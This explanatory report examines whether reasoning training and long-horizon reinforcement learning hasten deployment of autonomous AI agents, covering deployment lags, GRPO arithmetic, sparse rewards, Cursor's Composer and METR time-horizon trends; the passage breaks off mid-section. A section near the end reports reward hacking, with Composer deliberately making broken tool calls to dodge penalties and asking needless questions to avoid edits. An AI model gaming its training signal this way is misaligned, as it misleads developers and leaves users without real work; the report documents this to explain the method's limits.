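# Whether progress in AI reasoning and long-horizon reinforcement learning speeds up the deployment of autonomous systems, and what that means for timing

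## The question, the stages and the argument

In May 2025 OpenAI released Codex, an AI system that takes a programming task, edits the files, runs the tests and returns code for a person to review. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) says the company built it by taking o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and training it further with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks. A year later Codex had more than 5 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026).

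Since 2024 AI developers have put much of their effort into teaching language models to reason and to carry out long tasks with tools. People also hope for similar progress in driverless cars and robots. Forecasters disagree about how much this research affects when autonomous systems will be deployed. Some expect systems that work without supervision to spread quickly because the research is moving quickly. Others expect law, habit and the organisation of work to determine the speed, as they did for electricity. How long workers, firms and regulators have to prepare between a laboratory result and its everyday use depends on who is right.

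### The basic terms

A language model is a program that has learned to produce text from a very large amount of existing text. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. These steps use more computing power for each question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that they have brought especially large gains on harder problems in mathematics, software engineering and science.

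Much of the training behind these models is *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a task, and the training process then makes rewarded behaviour more likely and penalised behaviour less likely. One version relies on people to judge the answers. *Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards* (most of the literature writes "verifiable") instead uses an automatic check, such as whether a test suite passes or a mathematical answer is correct. *Long-horizon reinforcement learning* is reinforcement learning on tasks with many dependent steps, where the reward often comes only at the end.

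OpenAI used this last kind of training to build deep research, an agent that searches the web for five to thirty minutes and then writes a report with citations. According to *Introducing deep research* (2025), the company used the same reinforcement learning methods as for o1, its first reasoning model, but on hard browsing tasks. The model learned to plan a multi-step search and to backtrack when necessary.

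An *agent* is an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools towards a goal. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) contrasts chatbots, which answer questions, with agents, which accept a whole multi-step task and may inspect files, run commands and create documents along the way. An *autonomous system* is a software agent, vehicle or robot that acts for extended periods without a person approving each step. Bengio and colleagues include some of this autonomy in their definition of an agent as a system that pursues goals "with little to no human oversight". The two terms are better kept separate, because a program can be an agent without being autonomous. For example, a coding agent that asks permission before every command is not autonomous, but it becomes autonomous when its user turns off the permission requests and leaves it running overnight.

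Two measures of ability come up often in the debate. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The *doubling time* is how long that horizon takes to double. The other measure, the *Epoch Capabilities Index* from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score for a model's general ability.

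### From invention to diffusion

Bengio and colleagues define "deployment" as putting a system into operational use and making it available to users. These can be quite different events, since a widely available product may have few users.

The most widely used scheme for separating the events comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, who adapted it from an older theory of how innovations spread. *Invention* is the creation of a new method or model. *Innovation* is making a useful product from it. *Adoption* is people taking up the product and learning to use it, and *diffusion* is its spread through society, which usually requires organisations, laws and norms to change. A review of their work in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, gives an example in which the next version of a large language model is an invention, a better legal research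 tool that runs on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms take up the tool in large numbers.

Each stage has its own speed limits and its own evidence. The stages below roughly follow *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, which label the last two stages "early adoption" and "adaptation" and place both under diffusion.

| Stage | Example | What measures it | What slows it |
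|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding onto the same ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of how much the product helps its users | The gap between succeeding sometimes and succeeding reliably |
| Adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves, safety |
| Diffusion | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

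Much confusion comes from using evidence about one stage to settle a question about another. A model's passing the bar exam is evidence about invention, and Narayanan replies that lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions. In a 2025 guide to the framework in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, he and Kapoor make the same complaint about user numbers, writing that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a new capability overnight, but that does not show how many of them use it, for how long or for what.

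Later stages also feed back into earlier ones. Driverless cars took so long partly because developers needed field trials to gather data for the next generation of software. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on the framework, uses this point to argue that the pace of deployment limits the pace of progress.

### Three lags

The path from a research result to unsupervised use contains three intervals that someone could in principle measure with a calendar.

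| Lag | Starts with | Ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Release lag | A research result | The first product containing it that outsiders can use |
| Adoption lag | The product's release | Use by a stated share of people or firms |
| Autonomy lag | First use of the system | Permission for it to work without step-by-step supervision |

The start and end dates of the *release lag* both need care, although it looks the simplest of the three to measure. Companies rarely disclose when they first got a method to work, so the start date is usually a public announcement, and the measured lag is shorter than the true one by however long the company kept the method private. The lag also depends on which result is used as the start. Deep research ran on a version of o3 that OpenAI had not yet released, so the lag is negative if counted from o3's own release. Only a count from the earlier o1 methods gives a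 sensible figure.

OpenAI opened deep research to Pro subscribers on 2 February 2025, to those in Britain and much of Europe three days later, and to subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan on 25 February. By late April, free users had a few queries a month. By the table's definition, the release lag ends on 2 February, so a free user's wait after that date counts as adoption lag, even though OpenAI, not the user, caused it.

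An *adoption lag* can be measured only for a stated share of a stated population. OpenAI said at its developer day in late September 2026 that Codex and its sister product ChatGPT Work had more than 35 million weekly users, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). That equals about 3 per cent of the 1.2 billion people who use ChatGPT each week. Johnston and colleagues found that the use of Codex was nearly universal inside OpenAI. The adoption lag is therefore over for OpenAI's staff, whatever threshold one picks, but has barely begun for ChatGPT's users.

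Narayanan's table has no column for the *autonomy lag*, because the lag involves both individual users learning and rules changing. When OpenAI launched Codex, the agent could already work alone for up to thirty minutes in a sealed environment without internet access, but OpenAI still called it essential for users to review all of its code by hand before using it. The lag ends when users stop reviewing the code, whether or not they have good reason to stop, and a person may stop for routine bug fixes long before stopping for anything that handles money. With a driverless car, a regulator and the operating company largely make that decision.

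Some of the three lags can overlap, so the total delay can be shorter than their sum. A user can give a coding agent full control in the first week, years before most firms have bought one, so the autonomy lag falls within the adoption lag. With driverless taxis, the autonomy lag comes first, because a company has to remove the safety driver before it has a driverless service to expand.

### Two ways for a system to arrive sooner

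"Faster deployment" can mean that better systems reach use sooner because research produces them sooner, or that less time passes between a research result and its use. Suppose an agent able to run a firm's purchasing unaided would come out of research in January 2029 and reach ordinary use two years later, in January 2031. Ordinary use would come in January 2030 instead if the agent came out of research a year earlier and the lag stayed at two years, or if it came out of research on the original date and the lag fell to one year.

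The agent comes into ordinary use on the same date in both cases, but the public has more time to prepare if research is faster: two years between seeing the agent work and living with it, rather than the one year it has if the lag is shorter. The two cases also have different effects on the pace of later change, as calculated in a later section.

Usage figures seldom separate the effect of better models from other causes of growth. Johnston and colleagues report that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. The share of individual users who submitted at least one request for a task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold. Better models could explain both increases, but OpenAI also changed how Codex was packaged by launching a desktop app that February, and users had several more months of practice.

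### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting autonomous systems early has rarely had a tidy statement. Put as an argument, it goes:

1. Research on reasoning and long-horizon reinforcement learning made AI capabilities grow faster.
2. The results of that research reach products within months, and the interval is shrinking.
3. Limited capability, more than cost, law or organisation, has held autonomous systems back.
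4. Deployment in turn speeds up the growth of capabilities.

*Conclusion:* autonomous systems will spread sooner than past lags suggest.

The argument depends most on the third premise. If limited capability is what holds these systems back, faster progress removes the obstacle sooner. But if the obstacle is law or organisation, faster research mostly produces more systems that nobody is yet allowed or able to use. The conclusion still follows without the fourth premise, but with less acceleration. The second premise could not support much on its own, because the release lag is already down to months and shortening it further can save only months.

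**Faster capability growth.** The obvious evidence against the first premise would be that time horizons doubled no faster after the first reasoning models than before, or that an Epoch index climbed at the same rate throughout. A more awkward finding would be that growth did speed up, but only in fields such as programming and mathematics, where automatic checks are easy to write. Much of the work people want autonomous systems to do has no such check. And if developers sharply increased their spending on computing power in the same years, it would be hard to tell from the trend whether that spending or the new training methods had sped up growth.

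The claim that **release lags are short and shrinking** is two claims, and either could be false while the other is true. If the dates of results and products showed a constant interval, lags would not be shrinking, though they could still be short. When a company announces a result and a product on the same day, the measured lag is zero, but that reflects its publicity more than its engineering. Growing reliance on *internal use*, meaning that AI companies keep their strongest models for their own work, would damage the argument because those results never reach a product. *Open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, partly limit this problem because outsiders can build products without waiting for the company.

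The two camps disagree less about this premise than they seem to. Narayanan and Kapoor also call the deployment of new capabilities instantaneous, but they think removing this bottleneck has probably made diffusion only slightly faster.

**Capability as the main obstacle.** This view is disputed. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel dismisses talk of slow diffusion as "cope for missing capabilities". Patel argues that a model that matched a human worker would be easier to bring into a firm than a new employee, because it could read the company's files in minutes and the firm could copy an instance it already trusted instead of risking an unknown hire. Patel also cites the writer Steven Byrnes's comparison with skilled immigrants, who fit into an economy immediately, as an equally able AI should. Patel's other evidence is that knowledge workers earn tens of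 trillions of dollars a year and firms would pay trillions for software that could replace them, yet AI companies' income was about four orders of magnitude short of that.

Neither point is decisive. An immigrant engineer works under contracts, licences and liability rules written for people. Slow diffusion would also produce low revenue, so low revenue doesn't show which explanation is right. Better evidence against the premise would be a capable, affordable system that is on sale but goes unused, or still works under close supervision. The best evidence would be the same system spreading in one place but not in another with different rules.

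Even if Patel is right, the argument also requires that current research supply the missing capability, which Patel doubts. A biologist Patel knows had to judge whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that this was a textbook problem and easy to train for. Patel replies that every job contains hundreds of such small judgements, particular to one laboratory's slides or one firm's habits, and that nobody will build a training programme for each. On this view, the missing capability is learning on the job, which Patel expects to take another five to ten years to reach human level. Someone can therefore accept the third premise and still reject the conclusion.

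**Deployment feeding back into capability.** Patel also describes a version of the fourth premise, in which agents do jobs and bring what they have learned back to a central model. It would count against the premise if models improved just as fast at work they had not yet done as at work they did every day, or if the useful practice came from somewhere other than deployment. Patel describes a supply chain of companies that build artificial environments where models practise using a web browser or a spreadsheet, and these environments need no customers. Internal use raises a similar difficulty, because if AI speeds up research inside AI companies, capabilities can accelerate while very little reaches the public.

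Narayanan accepts the feedback loop but draws the opposite conclusion from it. In his view, models have finished learning from the internet and must now learn by doing, so adoption "puts a speed limit on innovation". The more a system's progress depends on experience in the field, the longer a cautious regulator or reluctant customer can delay the next version as well as the current one.

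## How reasoning training and long-horizon reinforcement learning produce working agents

OpenAI built Codex by training an existing reasoning model further on coding tasks. The method behind this kind of training is simple enough to work through by hand, and the arithmetic explains why it works less well on long tasks. Much of the research on fixing this problem builds on the same arithmetic.

### The training loop

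Take a bug in a program, together with a test suite that fails until someone fixes the bug. Training on this task goes as follows:

1. The model attempts the fix several times. The attempts differ because a language model picks each *token* (a word or piece of a word) partly at random.
2. The test suite runs on each attempt. An attempt that passes earns a reward of 1, and any other earns 0.
3. A formula compares each attempt's reward with the rest of the group.
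4. The training software adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens in the better attempts become more probable and those in the worse attempts less probable. The loop then starts again on another task with the slightly changed model.

For the comparison, many developers use *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It gives each attempt an *advantage*:

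*advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation*

Suppose two of eight attempts pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each success gets (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = +1.73 and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. Rare results count for more, so if only one attempt had passed, it would have got +2.65. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the exact figures depend on how the standard deviation is computed. Dividing the sum of squared deviations by seven instead of eight, which is also common, gives +1.62 and −0.54.

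Every token in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage, which raises or lowers the token's probability. Clipping keeps these changes small by limiting how far one update can move a token's probability. A penalty that grows as the model drifts from an earlier copy of itself also keeps them small. The usual method before GRPO needed a second model, about as large as the first, to predict the reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves a lot of memory and computation.

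Some developers have since dropped the division by the standard deviation. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) from Cursor, a company that sells an AI code editor, explains that the division can magnify trivial differences between attempts. If all eight attempts are correct but four score 1.00 and four score 0.99 because they ran slightly long, the division turns those scores into +1 and −1, the same values as if half the group had failed outright.

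In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek applied the plain reinforcement learning loop to an existing base model. The model made 16 attempts at each question, and DeepSeek checked only the final answer and its format. After 10,400 rounds of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million attempts, the model's score on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. The training included no worked examples of reasoning, but the model's chains of reasoning grew longer and it increasingly went back over its own steps.

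### Why long tasks are hard

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, all eight fail with probability (1 − *p*)⁸.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Groups of eight with no success |
|---|---|
| 25% | 10% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 5% | 66% |
| 1% | 92% |

In *Tev*, Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) use this calculation to explain why long tasks provide little training signal. On the long tasks they studied, an open model without special training succeeds about one time in ten or less. A task of only 44 steps is enough to reach the bottom row, since a model that gets each step right nine times in ten completes the whole task about once in a hundred attempts.

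Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) proved a more general version in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*. If a task consists of *n* subproblems and the model solves each with probability *p*, the ratio of useful signal to noise in the update shrinks in proportion to *p* raised to the power *n*/2, so it decays exponentially with the length of the task. In one of their simulations, one success took more than 12 million attempts.

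Taking more attempts per task barely helps with the hardest tasks. *AdaC-GRPO* (2026) reports that in one experiment with hard visual Sudoku puzzles, 99.9% of groups of four attempts gave no training signal, as did 99.4% of groups of sixteen.

The problem also occurs outside agent training. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave a small model 32 attempts at each problem in a standard mathematics collection, and it failed all 32 on more than half of the problems. Training then keeps improving the model on problems it can already solve and stalls on the others. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that the larger the share of problems with no correct attempt, the worse the model performed, with a correlation of −0.86 across training checkpoints. The correlation alone can't show which causes which, but the zero advantages give a reason to expect this pattern.

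Even when a group of attempts includes a success, the reward gives limited information about which actions helped. An agent may take hundreds of actions before the tests run, and the single reward at the end applies equally to all of them. If an attempt fails because of one disastrous action among 199 sensible ones, training makes all 200 less probable. Training on a lucky success also makes its mistakes more probable. Researchers call this the *credit assignment* problem. These errors average out over enough attempts, since good actions appear more often in successes, but long attempts are too expensive to run in large numbers.

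### Easier tasks first

One remedy is to choose tasks that the model can sometimes solve, then make them harder as it improves. In the Sudoku experiment, a model that had first trained on easier puzzles got no learning signal from 54.7% of its groups of eight attempts at hard puzzles, compared with 99.7% without the easier training. Larger groups also became worthwhile after that training, and with sixteen attempts per group the share fell to 43.0%. *h1* (2025) proves, for a simplified model of multi-step tasks, that gradually lengthening the tasks reduces the number of attempts needed from exponential in the task's length to polynomial.

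Increases in the difficulty of training problems have to be the right size. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) compared training schedules over three random seeds. Results improved when training moved from medium to moderately harder problems, but consistently got worse when it moved on to still harder ones.

Developers can also keep the task the same and limit how long the agent may work on it. *Long-MDR* (2026), on agents that research questions using both text and images, describes starting with a low limit on tool calls and raising it later. Otherwise, an untrained agent that loses track of the task early will make dozens of expensive calls without making progress. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) did the same with time limits while training an agent to reproduce machine-learning papers, which can take over twelve hours.

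When Qu and colleagues trained a model on a mix of easy and hard problems, it improved quickly at first, then levelled off and ended up solving fewer hard problems than when it trained on hard problems alone. They succeeded by showing the model the opening of a human-written solution and letting it continue from there. Some attempts then succeeded, and the improvement carried over to the same problems without the hint. This method requires that someone has already solved the problem.

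### Rewards for partial progress

The other way to get a signal from failures is to score them by how far they got, which requires knowing the correct intermediate states. Hu and colleagues get these by building each task backwards. A program generates a correct end state, such as a clean retail database, then damages the files and records how. Since the program has the correct answer for every stage of the repair, it can grade the agent's files after every turn.

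In one of their examples, eight attempts to build a warehouse database all scored zero under the pass-or-fail check. Two had submitted an incomplete database, five had reached the text limit, and one had built the whole database correctly but never submitted it. Partial scores separate these attempts, so the model can learn from the group.

A model trained on partial scores could learn to collect them without ever finishing the task. To prevent this, Hu and colleagues give a failed attempt at most 0.25 and a successful one always 1.25. Fu and colleagues guard against a related error, in which an attempt that follows the reference solution most of the way outscores one that reaches the answer by a better route. They give any attempt that reaches the answer credit for every intermediate point, including those it skipped.

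Hu and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model on their 1,170 tasks. On the computing and mathematics part of the Agents' Last Exam benchmark, it solved 28% of tasks at least once in five attempts, matching GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They had modelled the training tasks on that benchmark, so the comparison somewhat favours the small model. But its success rate was also 150% higher than its base model's on a subset of Terminal-Bench 4.0, which they had not trained it for.

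Where no such answer key exists, the model can help assign credit to individual steps. Agents on long tasks periodically summarise their work to save space. In *Self-Credit* (2026), the model cites the turns that mattered most as it writes these summaries, and training gives those turns extra weight after comparing them across successful and failed attempts. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) instead describes a way to re-estimate each step's value once the outcome is known. In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on long tasks and found throughout that researchers create signals for individual steps because a single pass-or-fail signal becomes less informative as tasks lengthen.

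### Places to practise

All of this requires many tasks that come with checks. Software has plenty, because public code repositories record millions of reported bugs next to the changes that fixed them, and projects often include tests. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek describes using its own model as an agent to turn these records into *training environments*, sealed copies of a project in which a model can edit files and run the tests. DeepSeek kept an environment only if the known fix made at least one failing test pass and broke none that had passed before. It used 24,667 such coding tasks in training.

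Other developers report similar or larger collections. *GLM-5* (2026) reports over 10,000 environments across nine programming languages, and *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes about 800,000 tasks, some with bugs that the developers inserted.

These counts overstate the supply of long tasks. Hu and colleagues timed an AI agent on five earlier public collections, and its median attempt took two minutes or less, compared with about twelve minutes on their own tasks. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) describes a system that is meant to produce longer tasks by building them from whole repositories, but the system excludes any project that needs external services, a graphical interface or special hardware. Software in real use often needs these, so agents may train on simpler projects than the ones they work on after deployment.

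For work outside programming, DeepSeek had an agent create both the tasks and the checks for them. One task was to plan a three-day trip under rules about budgets and repeated restaurants, where a valid plan is hard to find but easy to verify. DeepSeek then discarded every task that its model failed in all 100 attempts. This filter avoids wasting groups of attempts on tasks the model can't solve, but it keeps the training close to what the model can already do.

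### Keeping track, and thinking longer

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, its *context window*, and a long task overflows it. Chen and colleagues stress that task length and window size are separate, because a system that summarises well can carry a long task through a small window. Cursor trains its Composer models to write a summary when the window fills up and continue from it. The final reward covers the summaries as well as the actions, so training makes summaries that lose important information less likely. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) reports that a small model trained to manage its small window did as well on long-document tests as a leading model with a million-token window. That training used examples written by stronger models and no reinforcement learning.

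Liu and colleagues' results are a reason not to credit reinforcement learning with all the improvement in agents. They first trained their model to imitate long attempts by Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which they split into overlapping pieces that fit the model's context window. Its score on reproducing papers rose from 38.6 to 55.9, and its average number of turns rose from 115 to 733. Reinforcement learning with growing time limits then raised the score to 62.6. Imitation produced well over twice as much of the gain as reinforcement learning, and it was possible only because a stronger agent already existed to copy.

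Developers can also improve a finished model's results by using more computation on each answer. DeepSeek sampled 16 answers to each AIME question and took the most common one, which raised the score from 77.9% to 86.7% with no further training. Voting works when the answer is a number, but not for a 400-line code change, because no two attempts match. Agents use the extra computation mostly for longer reasoning and more tool use, so customers wait longer and pay more. Cursor's training therefore penalises length. The penalty rises steeply at first and then flattens, so that the model stays quick on easy requests and can still work at length on hard ones.

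### What reasoning training was worth

Epoch AI has tried to express the gain from reasoning training as an amount of computing power. For a family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, its researchers fitted a curve relating scores on a benchmark to the computing power used in *pretraining* (the initial training on a huge body of text). They then used the curve to estimate how much computing power pretraining alone would need to reach a reasoning model's score. Dividing that amount by the computing power behind the corresponding ordinary model gives the *compute-equivalent gain*.

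On a set of hard science questions, o1's improvement over GPT-4o was equivalent to using about nine times as much computing power in pretraining. Across the benchmarks and the early OpenAI and Anthropic models that Epoch compared, the equivalent increase ranged from none to a hundredfold, with a central estimate of about tenfold. Epoch thinks the reasoning models most likely took less than 20% more computing power to train than their ordinary counterparts. If so, companies got the equivalent of a pretraining run ten times larger for a fraction of what the original run cost.

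Epoch compared versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and attributes roughly half of the gain to training and half to thinking longer at answer time. Extended thinking also made the model produce ten to twenty times as much text, which makes it more expensive to run and offsets part of the saving in training.

The tenfold estimate is rough, as Epoch acknowledges. It rests on few models and on guesses about which ordinary model each reasoning model was built from. It is best read as the order of magnitude of a one-time improvement. Because it covers only the first generation of reasoning models, we can't tell from it whether later rounds of the same training helped as much.

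### Why the path to a product is short

Reinforcement learning starts from an existing model, so a company can try an idea, keep what works and release the updated model without the huge undertaking of a new pretraining run. But the costs are growing. DeepSeek budgeted more than 10% of its pretraining cost for everything after pretraining, and argued that open models had fallen behind on hard tasks partly because their developers had spent too little at this stage.

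The company also doesn't need to have pretrained the model itself. For Composer 2, Cursor took Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, trained it further on code and then applied reinforcement learning. The score on Cursor's own benchmark, drawn from its engineers' real work, rose from 36.0 to 61.3. Cursor used the same method and open weights for Composer 2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* in the newsletter The Batch.

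Training a model in the same software it will run in once deployed also saves time. An agent consists of a model and a *harness*, the surrounding software that gives the model its tools, runs its commands and manages its memory. Cursor trained Composer 2 in the same harness its customers use, connected to a duplicate of the product's servers, so the model needed little adaptation after training.

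The scores suggest that this fit accounts for a good part of the improvement. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of bug fixing, Composer 2 scored 73.7. Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1 when Cursor ran it in its own harness, but Moonshot had reported 73.0 using a different one. The big gain on Cursor's tasks therefore nearly disappears on this test when each model runs in a setting that suits it, although a clear gain remains on Terminal-Bench, another public test. This hardly matters to Cursor's customers, but it means that a product's improvement can overstate general progress.

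Training of this kind used to require rewriting the training software for each new product. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) and *LEGO-RL* (2026) both describe general systems that connect existing harnesses to reinforcement learning, and LEGO-RL does this without modifying the harness's internals. Training can make a model depend on one harness. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) lists this among the main obstacles to training on long tasks, and the model's developers varied the harness during training to avoid it. Chen and colleagues add that the harness, more than the model, often limits how long a task an agent can finish. A product team can sometimes enable an agent to finish longer tasks through ordinary software engineering, without any training.

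Cursor trains Composer on its customers' live sessions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours that collects users' reactions to the current model, turns them into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases the new version. In a comparison using an earlier version of Composer, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. This is direct evidence that deployment feeds back into capability, though the gains are modest and reflect how well the agent suits its users more than how hard a task it can do.

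Robots and driverless cars benefit less from this kind of training. Jackson and colleagues note that coding suits reinforcement learning because a simulated coding environment can closely match the real one, which is much harder to achieve in robotics.

### Where the method runs out

Reasoning training has helped least with tasks whose results can't be checked automatically. Epoch found essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks it examined, and reasoning models are barely better than other models at writing fiction. Most benchmarks use questions with checkable answers, so the share of work that benefits little is probably larger than a tenth.

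As a substitute, DeepSeek uses a second model to grade general tasks against a written list of criteria, and Liu and colleagues graded reproduced papers in much the same way. But a model in training can learn to get high scores from the grader for behaviour that nobody wanted, which is called *reward hacking*. DeepSeek avoided such graders for R1's reasoning tasks for this reason. It did use them for general helpfulness, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because it had seen that longer exposure could lead to reward hacking.

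**Models can game automatic checks too.** Jackson and colleagues describe two cases in Composer. The training pipeline originally discarded any example with an incorrect tool call. Composer learned to make a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, because the failure then carried no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. As a result, its rate of editing began to fall sharply.

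Jackson and colleagues argue that live users make cheating harder to sustain, because people who want working code will notice. This argument has some merit, but both cases arose in live training, and Cursor caught the clarifying questions by monitoring its own statistics. The company has a fair chance of noticing cheating when a user reviews every edit, and a much smaller chance when the agent works unsupervised.

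**Long attempts make training slower as well as more expensive.** A developer can run the attempts within a round in parallel, but each round builds on the one before. If every attempt had taken twelve hours, DeepSeek's 10,400 rounds would have taken more than fourteen years. To save time, Liu and colleagues cut attempts off at limits such as two hours, and Cursor starts new attempts before the previous update has finished. Both are compromises, because the model then learns from unfinished work or from attempts by a slightly older version of itself.

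Reinforcement learning for agents also requires demanding infrastructure. Cursor's clusters each manage hundreds of thousands of small virtual machines, and crashes in such environments can be mistaken for failures by the model and corrupt the rewards. *SERA* (2026), by a five-person academic team, describes reinforcement learning for coding agents as hard for a team that small.

Longer tasks also slow user feedback. Composer's users currently react to most edits within an hour, which makes a five-hour cycle possible. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background and get user feedback only every few hours or less often. There will then be less feedback each day, though each response will carry more information because it will concern a finished piece of work.

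## Whether AI capabilities grew faster after reasoning models appeared

A new training method can raise the capabilities of every model that uses it by a fixed amount, after which progress continues at the old rate, or it can make each generation improve on the last by more than before. A one-time gain would only bring autonomous systems forward by some months, so the first premise requires a faster rate. Testing for a faster rate requires a measure that covers models from well before and well after September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. The time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) both go back far enough, and most of the debate is about them.

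### How METR estimates a time horizon

The time horizon comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced it in March 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure:

1. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt each task against the clock. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so one success in an hour and another in four hours make a two-hour task.
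2. An AI agent attempts the same tasks with the same instructions, six times each. An automatic check scores every run, and reviewers look for runs that gamed the check.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones, and reads off the length at which it crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

*log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)*

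where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the task's human time, *α* reflects the model's ability and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen. At 50% the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2 to the power *α*/*β*. With *α* = 4.2, *β* = 0.6 and time in minutes, that is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. The same model would succeed on 77% of tasks a quarter as long and 23% of tasks four times as long. Its horizon at 80% success would be only 26 minutes, so the 50% figure is a poor guide to dependable work.

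The horizon measures task difficulty, though people often take it for the length of time an agent can run alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times used to measure task length come from people new to the project, like a freelancer in the first week, and someone who knew the code would be quicker.

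### A shorter doubling time for recent models

Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the task collection from 170 to 228 and raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

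| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, models since 2019 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| January 2026, models since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| January 2026, models since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| January 2026, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

Some of this change comes from the tasks and not from the models. The old tasks had given a doubling time of 165 days for models since 2023. The January revision cut the estimated horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

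Comparing different starting dates on the same tasks gives better evidence of a speed-up. On the old tasks, the doubling time falls from 196 days for all models to 165 for those since 2023 and 109 for those since 2024. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had already noticed this pattern in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), with doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. The shorter windows contain few models, so the 89-day figure in particular deserves little weight.

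By early 2026 the tasks were also becoming too easy to measure the best models precisely. Cotra (2026), who had recently joined METR, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Very few of the remaining tasks were hard enough to distinguish one strong model from another. People had been timed completing only five of the 31 longest tasks, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

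The longer tasks in the November update raise that ceiling. Kinniment and colleagues found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. But exponential growth has a constant doubling time, so this finding alone does not show that the pace had risen again.

### Epoch's test of eight curves

If the estimated doubling time is shorter when the data start later, the cause could be a sudden acceleration, a gradual one or chance. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tried to distinguish these by comparing how well different kinds of curve predicted the performance of models not yet included in the fit.

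Epoch used four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combination of several mathematics tests, and results from WeirdML, a test in which a model writes machine-learning code for unusual problems. Taking the logarithm of the time horizon makes steady exponential growth appear as a straight line.

The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a single straight line. The second used separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, which allowed both a jump and a change of slope. The third allowed a bend at whatever date fitted best. The other five accelerated smoothly, from a line with a slight logarithmic upturn, through quadratic, power-law and exponential curves, to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

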